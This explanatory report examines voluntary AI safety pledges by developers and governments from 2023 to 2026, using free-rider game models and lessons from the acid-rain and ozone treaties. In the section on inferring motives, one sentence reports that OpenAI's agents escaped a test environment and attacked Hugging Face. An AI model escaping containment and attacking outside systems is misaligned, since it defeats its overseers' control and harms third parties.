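# What drives voluntary AI safety pledges by developers and states

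## What is a voluntary AI safety pledge, and which ones have been made?

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that a company or government makes without being legally required to. Most of the companies that make these pledges are developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own advanced AI models. The current run of pledges began in July 2023, when seven companies gave the White House a list of promises about testing, security and openness. Governments followed that November with a joint declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. By December 2026 the pledges included texts from several more summits, a short accord that the US president signed with the heads of six companies, and ten principles that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace.

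These pledges range in strength from governments agreeing that AI should be trustworthy to companies promising not to build a model if they cannot contain its dangers.

### The vocabulary of the pledges

Most pledges cover only *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Where the 2023 White House commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* pointed out. That wording left out every model already on the market, including GPT-4. The companies that signed a later pledge in Seoul used a broader definition, which includes models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under either definition, a model can fall outside the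 pledge because its rivals improve.

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system with the methods a hostile user might try, to find its weaknesses. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### Voluntary, politically binding, legally binding

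The White House promises of 2023 were voluntary: no statute obliged the seven companies to make them, and the announcement contained no enforcement terms. But breaking a voluntary pledge can still carry a legal risk that a developer who had promised nothing would not face. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has authority over deceptive business practices and has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as one.

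*Politically binding* is a looser term, without an agreed definition. Diplomats tend to use it for a text that is not a treaty but that governments adopt expecting one another to honour it. A state that ignores such a text breaks no law, though other signatories may complain. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is an example, though even this label may overstate its force. The Independent's *The AI summit was a good first step* (2023) quotes clauses in which governments agreed to focus on identifying shared risks and on building "respective risk-based policies", which leaves each country to write its own. Donald Trump called the September 2026 accord, which creates no legal duty, "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

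A *legally binding* text is one that a state or a company must obey. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that, once in force, binds the countries that have ratified it. Canada signed it at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*, and also endorsed a joint statement on AI there that creates no obligations. For a company, the equivalent of a ratified treaty is a statute. At least three US states had safety laws for frontier AI by September 2026, going by the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Because of such laws, whether a promise counts as a pledge depends on what the law required when the promise was made. A company's 2023 promise that went beyond the law at the time was a pledge, even if it may only restate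 the law three years later.

### Four kinds of pledge

The simplest kind of pledge is a developer's own policy, which the company writes, interprets and can rewrite. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps an index of such documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

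In a joint pledge, several developers accept the same wording, and a government brokers and announces it. The White House promises of 2023 and the Seoul promises of 2024 were both made this way. An observer can hold all the companies to the same list of promises, though the companies are not answerable for one another. Chinese developers also made a joint pledge in December 2024. METR lists an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, on how closely that pledge mirrors the Seoul text.

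A declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. The Bletchley summit produced the first on frontier AI, backed by 28 countries and the European Union, according to Tech Digest's *Countries agree to responsible AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Summits in Paris and New Delhi produced others. The Paris declaration had more signatories but gave less attention to safety. ANI's *AI Action Summit in Paris calls for human-centric approach towards AI use* (2025) counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The version in the Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six priorities, one of which mentions safety, in a list of adjectives that also includes "open", "inclusive" and "ethical".

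Finally, companies sometimes endorse a set of principles without signing it. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are the clearest case. The companies helped draft them and, by the BBC's account, agreed to them, but none formally signed, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Royal sources cited the companies' role in the drafting and presence at the launch as evidence of voluntary support, but the promise is weak without signatures.

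These categories overlap. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, for example, is both a declaration and a joint pledge. The leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and the heads of ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. Four civil society organisations, including LawZero and SaferAI, also signed, as Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reported.

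Companies that signed the Paris Call agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of trouble and shut systems down when they go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Governments and companies also agreed to work towards a public store of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers could compare models. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* correctly called the document a "non-binding communiqué". Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed when it came out.

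### The eight White House promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July 2023 pledge. It groups eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies said they would:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security such as biological and cyber attacks;
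2. share information with one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a body or forum that could also develop common standards;
3. invest in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders, so as to keep unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images came from an AI system, such as watermarks;
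6. publish reports on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits and the uses it does and does not suit;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some items are more definite than others. Under the third, each company must limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it and must run a programme to detect insider threats. The sixth calls for a document with specified contents, including the results of adversarial tests and the safety evaluations that the company can responsibly disclose. The seventh and eighth set only a general direction, and almost any large technology company could probably claim to be following it already. The watermarking promise exempts audiovisual content that people can easily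 tell from reality, and the companies included the default voices of AI assistants in that category.

The pledge also has an expiry condition. It lasts until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force.

None of the eight commitments specifies when a company must stop developing or releasing a model. A developer could red-team a model, find that it could substantially help someone build a weapon, publish the finding and release the model anyway without violating the commitments as worded.

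### What developers promised in Seoul

The Seoul pledge of May 2024, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was meant to fill that gap. The British and South Korean governments announced it at the second summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Sixteen companies signed at first, a more varied group than the seven that signed the White House pledge. They included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025. METR counts twenty in all, including the later signatories 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia.

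The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the eight White House promises in shorter form as "current best practices". Seoul's main additions were three further promises. Each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, due in France. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately reduced. And it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

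Suppose a developer decides that none of its models may give an untrained person the means to make a dangerous pathogen. It writes this threshold into its framework, explains how it chose it and gives examples of what would cross it. It then tests each new frontier model before release and, where appropriate, during training. When one model comes close to the threshold, the developer trains it to refuse requests for help making dangerous pathogens, tightens security around the weights and estimates the remaining risk. Work on the model may continue if that risk is below the threshold, but the developer has promised to stop if no available measure can reduce it enough.

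Developers make almost every judgement in that sequence. They choose the thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and they run or commission the tests. They may continue development only if they "assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", but the text does not require any outsider to agree.

The signatories did accept some limits on this freedom. Thresholds should be specific enough to tell whether a model has crossed them. A company may change its approach as the science develops, but it must do so publicly and give reasons. It must also be open about how it carries out the pledge, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as its own government. The wording on outside scrutiny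 is weaker. Companies will explain "how, if at all" governments, researchers, civil society and the public take part in judging whether they keep to their frameworks, so a company could satisfy this clause by saying that it involves none of them.

### The pledges in order of date

The table covers joint pledges, declarations and principles. It leaves out developers' own policies because developers revise them too often for a single date to mean much. The last column lists only the compliance check that came with each text.

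| Date | Pledge | Who made it | What they promised | Check provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House promises | Seven companies | Eight measures on testing, security and openness | Public reports on new models; no enforcement terms |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | To identify shared risks from frontier AI and cooperate on research | None, apart from further summits |
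| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a framework, set thresholds and stop if risk stays above them | Published frameworks; outside review optional |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments, China | DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | Measures that mirror the Seoul text | No legal enforcement |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | To make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and to widen access | None for safety |
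| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Governments at the AI Impact Summit | To widen access to AI and cooperate on trustworthy systems | None |
| 21 September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Support for testing before release, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | None yet; the institution would "enable verification" |
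| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Heads of six companies, with President Trump | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | The external auditor; no penalties |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society bodies | Common risk assessment, early warnings and shared information | Some independent testing; no stated enforcement |
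| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without signing | Ten principles on human control, honesty and fair sharing of benefits | None, and no duty to report |

The accord of 29 September includes external auditing, which sounds like the firmest check in the table. But the text does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted.

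Two of the rows barely count as pledges, because the people behind them mostly describe what others should do. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders call on companies to accept mandatory testing and on members of the United Nations to explore a new institution. Their own governments would develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another, but the text sets no deadline. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

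The Dumfries House Principles are worded similarly. One of them, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), states that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". It does not specify what Google or OpenAI will do differently. The Seoul signatories kept considerable latitude, but each committed to publishing a document by a set date.

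## Why would a company or a state promise restraint that no law requires?

Under the Seoul pledge, a developer must stop work on a model if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The developer would lose time and sales by stopping, while everyone else, including its rivals, would share the extra safety. Developers are therefore tempted to *free ride*, which means to benefit from others' restraint without exercising any themselves. Governments face the same temptation when they consider holding back their own AI industries or cutting their own carbon emissions.

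Many people inside the AI companies believe that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees acknowledged this in a petition for an internationally coordinated slowdown, which they signed in the summer of 2026. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though all would gain if all cooperated.

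### The free-rider problem in numbers

In a hypothetical example, five developers each decide whether to pay for a safeguard that makes a shared disaster less likely. Each safeguard costs its buyer c = 10 and is worth b = 4 to each of the five.

If all five developers pay, each gains 5 × 4 = 20 and spends 10, for a net gain of 10. A developer that refuses while the other four pay gains 16 and spends nothing. A developer that pays alone spends 10 to gain 4. Whatever the others do, each developer is better off by c − b = 6 if it does not pay. So nobody pays, and each developer misses the net gain of 10.

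Reputation can change the result. Suppose customers, recruits or investors would give a careful developer business or goodwill worth R, but only if they can see that it has paid, which happens with probability p. Paying is then worthwhile when

b + pR ≥ c

With R = 8, the condition becomes 4 + 8p ≥ 10, so p must be at least 0.75.

If developers come to think the disaster is more likely or more damaging, b rises. If it rises from 4 to 7, a p of 0.375 is enough to justify restraint. At b = 10, a developer would restrain itself even if nobody could see it doing so.

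*Verification* means using evidence that a party does not control to establish whether it is keeping its pledge. Poor verification lowers p. If p drops to 0.5, the expected reward falls to 4 and the developer stops paying, unless R rises to 12. People also have to notice the evidence, since backsliding brings public outrage or government action only if people and governments are watching, as Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

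The formula assumes that the reward goes to the developer that earned it, which often fails in practice. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes how chemical companies shared one reputation. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. When outsiders cannot tell firms apart, a careful firm's efforts also improve the standing of careless ones, which can then free ride. Firms can also free ride on others' efforts to avoid regulation, since the whole industry benefits when legislators drop a bill.

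### When fear of harm is enough

In the illustration, a developer gains 4 from its own safeguard no matter how many other developers adopt one. That is probably wrong for the largest risks, because one developer's caution does little good if a reckless rival causes the disaster anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the better of the two AIs gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a firm in the lead pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be stable. The firms in this model care only about profit, so fear of harm can produce restraint without any concern for the public.

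*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges in a simpler game. Two developers that both play safe earn 59 each. One that races against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and leaves the rival with 5.4. If both race, each earns 68 if it escapes. Let d be the chance that a racing developer loses everything:

- Against a safe rival, safety pays when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − d), which means d of at least about 0.515.
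- Against a racing rival, safety pays only when 5.4 ≥ 68(1 − d), which means d of at least about 0.921.

Between those two values, each developer wants to make the same choice, safety or racing, that it expects from the other. The thresholds depend on the payoffs, and a smaller prize for racing would lower the first one.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call this middle case "Trust" when it arises between states. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Based on surveys of researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. As the cost of a catastrophe rises relative to the prize for winning safely, the states go from both racing, with neither willing to stop, to both preferring a pause. The temptation to race is strongest when the cost and the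 prize are nearly equal. Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the cost as they perceive it, so a convincing warning could change a government's policy even if the danger stayed the same.

In the middle range, a pledge may help even without a reward for keeping it or a penalty for breaking it, because each side needs only a reason to expect restraint from the other. But the pledge has to be believable. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

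### Making a pledge and keeping it

A developer that promises a safeguard has not yet paid for it. If outsiders can never detect a breach, the promise doesn't force the developer to spend anything, so one that doesn't intend to pay for the safeguard can make the promise as easily as one that does. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk*.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested promises of this kind with 195 students in groups of five. Each group had 100 chips, most of them expensive to give up. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The players proposed a group target, announced non-binding pledges and then contributed. In some versions, they also graded one another, to imitate the review of national targets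 under the Paris climate agreement.

On average, pledges fell short of the targets and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading raised the targets and the pledges but had little effect on contributions. The largest difference, a 19% rise when grading came at the end, was of borderline statistical significance. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. When players graded one another halfway through, they based their grades on contributions rather than pledges, so they seem to have understood that a high pledge was not a good guide to behaviour.

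A party can also keep its word because it promised very little. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) had groups of three choose how much to produce. Producing more raised income but also the risk of disaster for everyone. Players could pledge a limit, and in some versions they paid a fine for every unit above it. Most joined the agreements and met their pledges, but production did not fall, even with the fines, which players could avoid by pledging a generous limit or by staying out. Developers that write their own safety frameworks can also set generous limits. Better verification would show whether they respect their thresholds, but a company doesn't have to restrain itself to respect a threshold it never expects to reach.

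The opposite of cheap talk is a *costly signal*. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as pledges or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. CSET distinguishes four kinds:

- *Tying hands* means making a promise in front of an audience that will object if the sender breaks it, such as a public pledge to test models.
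- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due over time, as with continuing verification or a system for accounting for the AI chips in data centres.
- *Reducible costs* come at the start, but the sender can recover them through later actions. Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret is an example.

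Tying hands can make up the shortfall in the illustration, where restraint leaves a developer 2 worse off at p = 0.5. Suppose a developer loses L if outsiders catch it breaking a public pledge, and they catch half of all breaches. Breaking the pledge then carries an expected loss of 0.5 × L, which offsets the shortfall once L reaches 4. If outsiders can never catch a breach, no value of L is large enough.

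A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, a board member described the new policy as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

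### Promising restraint if others do the same

Anthropic's reason for the change was the free-rider problem. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company warns that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

A *conditional pledge* is meant to solve this problem. Each of the five developers could promise to pay for the safeguard only if the other four do. A developer that refused would release the others from their promises, so it could no longer collect 16 at their expense. It would get 10 if everyone paid and 0 if nobody did, so it would pay.

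The group does not need to include everyone. If three developers pay, each spends 10 and gains 12, so three can make a deal that leaves each 2 ahead. The other two gain 12 without spending anything, which the three may resent, but any of the three that left would lose its 2. Lenox reports something similar in Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's voluntary programme. Large companies such as Dow and DuPont, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, stayed in even though others were free riding.

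Much of the work on conditional pledges comes from climate policy. *How to design climate negotiations* (MacKay et al., 2015) sums up the idea as "I will if you will" and argues that individual pledges and reviews cannot solve the free-rider problem. It proposes a common carbon price instead. *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, by Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, explains that this reassures each country that it must contribute only if all the others follow the same rule. According to *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, a country can then safely argue for a high price, because it will not have to charge that price unless the whole coalition does. If each country sets its own target, the one that aims highest pays the most.

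Some experimental evidence supports this. In the *Negotiating Climate Cooperation Data and Code* study, people who negotiated a common pledge cooperated substantially more than those who negotiated individual ones. It helped if the pledge was a single number that applied to everyone. But Del Ponte and colleagues note that the experiment had no comparison group without pledges, so it shows only which kind of pledge worked better.

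For AI, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause and notify the others, who would also pause related work, so that the first developer would not fall behind for having tested. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a mixture of the two approaches in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic promises unconditionally to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Limits on the speed of progress would need coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any such limits. They would raise p in the illustration, which must be high for a conditional pledge because each party has to know whether the others are complying.

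A conditional pledge can also commit its signer to nothing. If it binds only when every rival joins, a single holdout releases everyone, and a company that expects a holdout can sign without risk. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, makes this complaint about a slowdown pledge that Anthropic made in June 2026. Developers also have more freedom to act alone than the condition implies. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. In November Anthropic did so alone, delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It seems a leading developer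 can sustain some restraint alone, though perhaps not a long pause.

### Why motives are hard to infer

The reason for a pledge affects how long the pledge is likely to last. A developer that wants a good reputation has less reason to comply once nobody is looking, while one that fears an accident has reason to comply for as long as the danger lasts.

Anthropic's own explanation is weak evidence of its motives, because a company frightened of AI and a company with shares to sell could have published the same essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. That may well be sincere, but it also describes a commercial advantage. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, said of the September essay that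 investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's credibility on safety.

Motives are also often hard to tell apart by timing, because the pressures behind them tend to rise together. By that September, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the technology could kill everyone, lawmakers were beginning to act, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fear, public pressure, the threat of regulation and concern for reputation would each have made a safety announcement likely that month.

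A party may also promise what it was going to do anyway. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* argues that China had virtually stopped increasing its coal use by 2014 because of smog, and then wrote the change into its pledge for the Paris agreement. Keeping such a pledge requires almost nothing extra of the party, and outsiders can learn almost nothing from compliance about why the party made it. To detect this, an outsider needs to know what the party planned before it promised, and companies rarely publish their plans.

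### Observations that would tell the motives apart

The four motives lead to different expectations about when a party pledges, what it promises, whom it tells and what it does later.

| Observation | Reputation | Pressure from the public and civil society | Fear of harm | Avoiding regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Near a product launch, a share sale or a rival's pledge | After a campaign, protest or resignation | After new evidence of danger, even if the public has not heard of it | When a bill or rule is close to adoption |
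| Content | Measures that are easy to see and advertise | What the campaigners asked for | Measures against the worst risks, even if costly or invisible | A milder version of the expected law |
| Choice of audience | Customers, investors and recruits | Campaigners, employees and journalists | People who can reduce the danger, including rivals, sometimes in private | Legislators and regulators |
| After attention fades | Compliance slips where outsiders cannot see it | Compliance slips once the campaign ends | Restraint continues while the danger does | Restraint weakens once the bill fails |

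Restraint that a company did not expect to reveal would be the best evidence of fear, because pR then drops out of the formula and only b can offset the cost. Outsiders will seldom learn of such cases, and a company that reveals one later stands to gain from doing so.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic first disclosed its training delay in its October share prospectus, as a risk to investors, and presented it to the public as a safety measure only after the shares had begun trading. Because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, the earlier disclosure to investors is a reason to believe that the delay was real, though it does not show why Anthropic chose to delay.

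Behaviour after attention fades is more revealing, but it can also mislead. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2025 it removed the promise. Wildeford treats this as part of a pattern in which companies make bold promises under scrutiny and quietly withdraw them later. Google, however, cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. If those pressures raised c by making the promise harder to keep, even a sincere company might have given it up. Separating the two explanations would require comparing companies that faced the same change in c but different amounts of attention.

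Lenox distinguishes free riders, which stay out of a voluntary programme, from "laggards", which join for the good name but do not do the work. In Responsible Care, more polluting companies were generally more likely to join, and members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other firms. This makes it unlikely that fear of harm was the main motive for most members, and suggests that many wanted membership to protect their reputations. Lenox also compared four industry programmes and found that those that avoided attracting the worst performers had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

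## What pushed states into environmental agreements, and what made them comply?

Many environmental agreements are decades old, so researchers can see what members did after public attention faded. Most AI pledges are too recent for that. The environmental agreements differ in how tightly they bind their members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, sets binding limits for its members and restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that stay out. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985, on sulphur pollution in Europe, bound its members to a common percentage cut but carried no penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, members have a legal duty to prepare a climate target and report on it, as *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* explains, but each country decides what its target contains. This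 system, in which each party sets its own target and others examine its progress, is called *pledge and review*.

The Paris targets are therefore the closest match to AI pledges. The Montreal Protocol worked better than either of the others, but its success is weak evidence that unenforced promises would work.

### Vulnerability and cost

*The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) tries to explain why some governments push for strict rules while others resist them, using two facts about each country: how badly the pollution harms it, and how much it would have to spend to cut its own emissions (the cost of *abatement*). Together these give four types of country.

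| | Low cost of abatement | High cost of abatement |
|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher | Intermediate |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander | Dragger |

Pushers should make the strongest demands and draggers the weakest, with intermediates and bystanders in between. A country can change type. If a new technology makes abatement cheap, a dragger becomes a bystander and an intermediate becomes a pusher.

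The two facts correspond roughly to b and c in the earlier illustration, the benefit a party gets from its own restraint and the cost of that restraint. The scheme leaves out reputation and pressure from other governments, partly in reaction to earlier work. Sprinz (1992) complained that researchers had concentrated on cross-border pollution and neglected the domestic sources of environmental policy.

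Acid rain fits the scheme well. Sulphur dioxide from power stations and smelters falls as acid, often in another country. Soils and lakes in Norway and Sweden could not neutralise the acid, much of which came from abroad. Both countries burned little coal for electricity, so cutting their own emissions was fairly cheap. They campaigned for controls from the early 1970s. Britain burned a great deal of coal, and the prevailing winds carried much of the sulphur out to sea and to its neighbours. It refused to sign the Helsinki Protocol.

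West Germany also resisted controls until scientists reported in the early 1980s that its own forests were dying. The government changed sides in 1982, ordered its power stations to fit expensive filters and began pressing other countries to do the same. Abatement had not become cheaper, but Germans now believed they faced greater harm. The worst forecasts about the forests later turned out to be wrong, but the perceived danger was enough to change policy, as it was for the racing states that Roussel and colleagues modelled.

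Members of the Helsinki Protocol promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. All of them did, and together they cut emissions by more than half. But Britain, which did not join, also cut its emissions by roughly a third. France was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power for reasons unrelated to acid rain. The option of counting only what crossed the border suited the Soviet Union, which could comply by reducing emissions near its western frontier. In 2005, Ringquist and Kostadinova compared members with non-members, adjusting for differences between the two groups, and found no discernible effect of the protocol on emissions. Governments mostly seem to have signed because they were vulnerable to acid rain or expected to make the cuts anyway, and then did what they would have done without a treaty.

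### The ozone layer

In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. CFCs were then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

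American consumers switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants before their government acted, and in 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced that it would take CFCs out of its aerosols. The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Concern for reputation was unusually likely to sway manufacturers here, because shoppers could read on the can whether the maker had changed propellant, and the alternatives were cheap. Shoppers could not easily choose a refrigerator without CFCs, and the use of the chemicals in cooling, foams and solvents kept growing. The European Community, whose CFC producers exported heavily, did much less than the US. It capped production capacity and asked for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols.

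In 1975 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, voluntarily pledged in newspaper advertisements to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The pledge required nothing of DuPont at the time and left the company to judge the evidence. DuPont cut back its research into substitutes around 1980, as forecasts of ozone loss grew milder and further US regulation became less likely.

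In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed on a framework treaty that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station in Antarctica had fallen by about a third, an "ozone hole" that no forecast had predicted.

DuPont switched to supporting international limits on CFCs in September 1986. It indicated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Montreal Protocol followed a year later. Industrial countries promised to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century, while poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. Governments agreed to this before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, because they considered the risk serious enough to act on.

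DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out in early March 1988, when its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify one. In mid-March, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, and that CFCs were largely responsible for the Antarctic hole. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, although the treaty required only a 50% cut.

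The sequence of events suggests that fear of harm, more than business interest, explains the timing. DuPont's reversal in 1988 came within days of new evidence and went beyond what the law required. The harm was also large enough to justify restraint by one country acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States had complied, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. In the terms of the earlier illustration, b was many times c, so there was little incentive to free ride.

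Differences in industry, rather than fear, explain why the European Community and the United States took such different positions in the mid-1980s. Both had the same science, and their populations faced broadly similar risks of skin cancer. American companies had already given up CFC aerosols and expected their own government to regulate further, partly because an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued to force it to. A global treaty would impose the same limits on their European competitors. DuPont also wanted rules because the substitutes were more expensive than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if the law took CFCs off the market. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and a company that invented the replacements could hope to earn more from them.

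Commercial interest therefore helps to explain why DuPont wanted a binding treaty, and evidence of harm explains why it acted when it did. The company had not acted on its 1975 pledge while the evidence was weaker and no rule was expected. The pledge was not empty, since DuPont eventually kept it, but by then the treaty had removed most of the commercial risk. An AI developer that stops work on a frontier model is usually in a worse position, because it has no replacement product that a rule would make more valuable.

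Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme fits the ozone case less well than it fits acid rain. Their measures place the United States among the intermediates and West Germany among the draggers, yet the United States led the push for controls and West Germany came to support strict ones. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta regard both classifications as problematic. The scheme leaves out what moved the two governments: earlier domestic bans, lawsuits, green voters and an industry that saw a market in substitutes.

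### What kept the ozone treaty together

To avoid relying on the goodwill of countries with less to gain, the negotiators made the treaty take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. This made it a conditional pledge of the kind discussed earlier, since no country had to restrain itself while most of the big consumers remained unbound.

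Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. In the earlier illustration, restraint left a party 6 worse off, so it would join if it would lose at least 6 in trade by staying outside. Members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because without it CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Nearly every country joined, so members rarely needed to enforce it.

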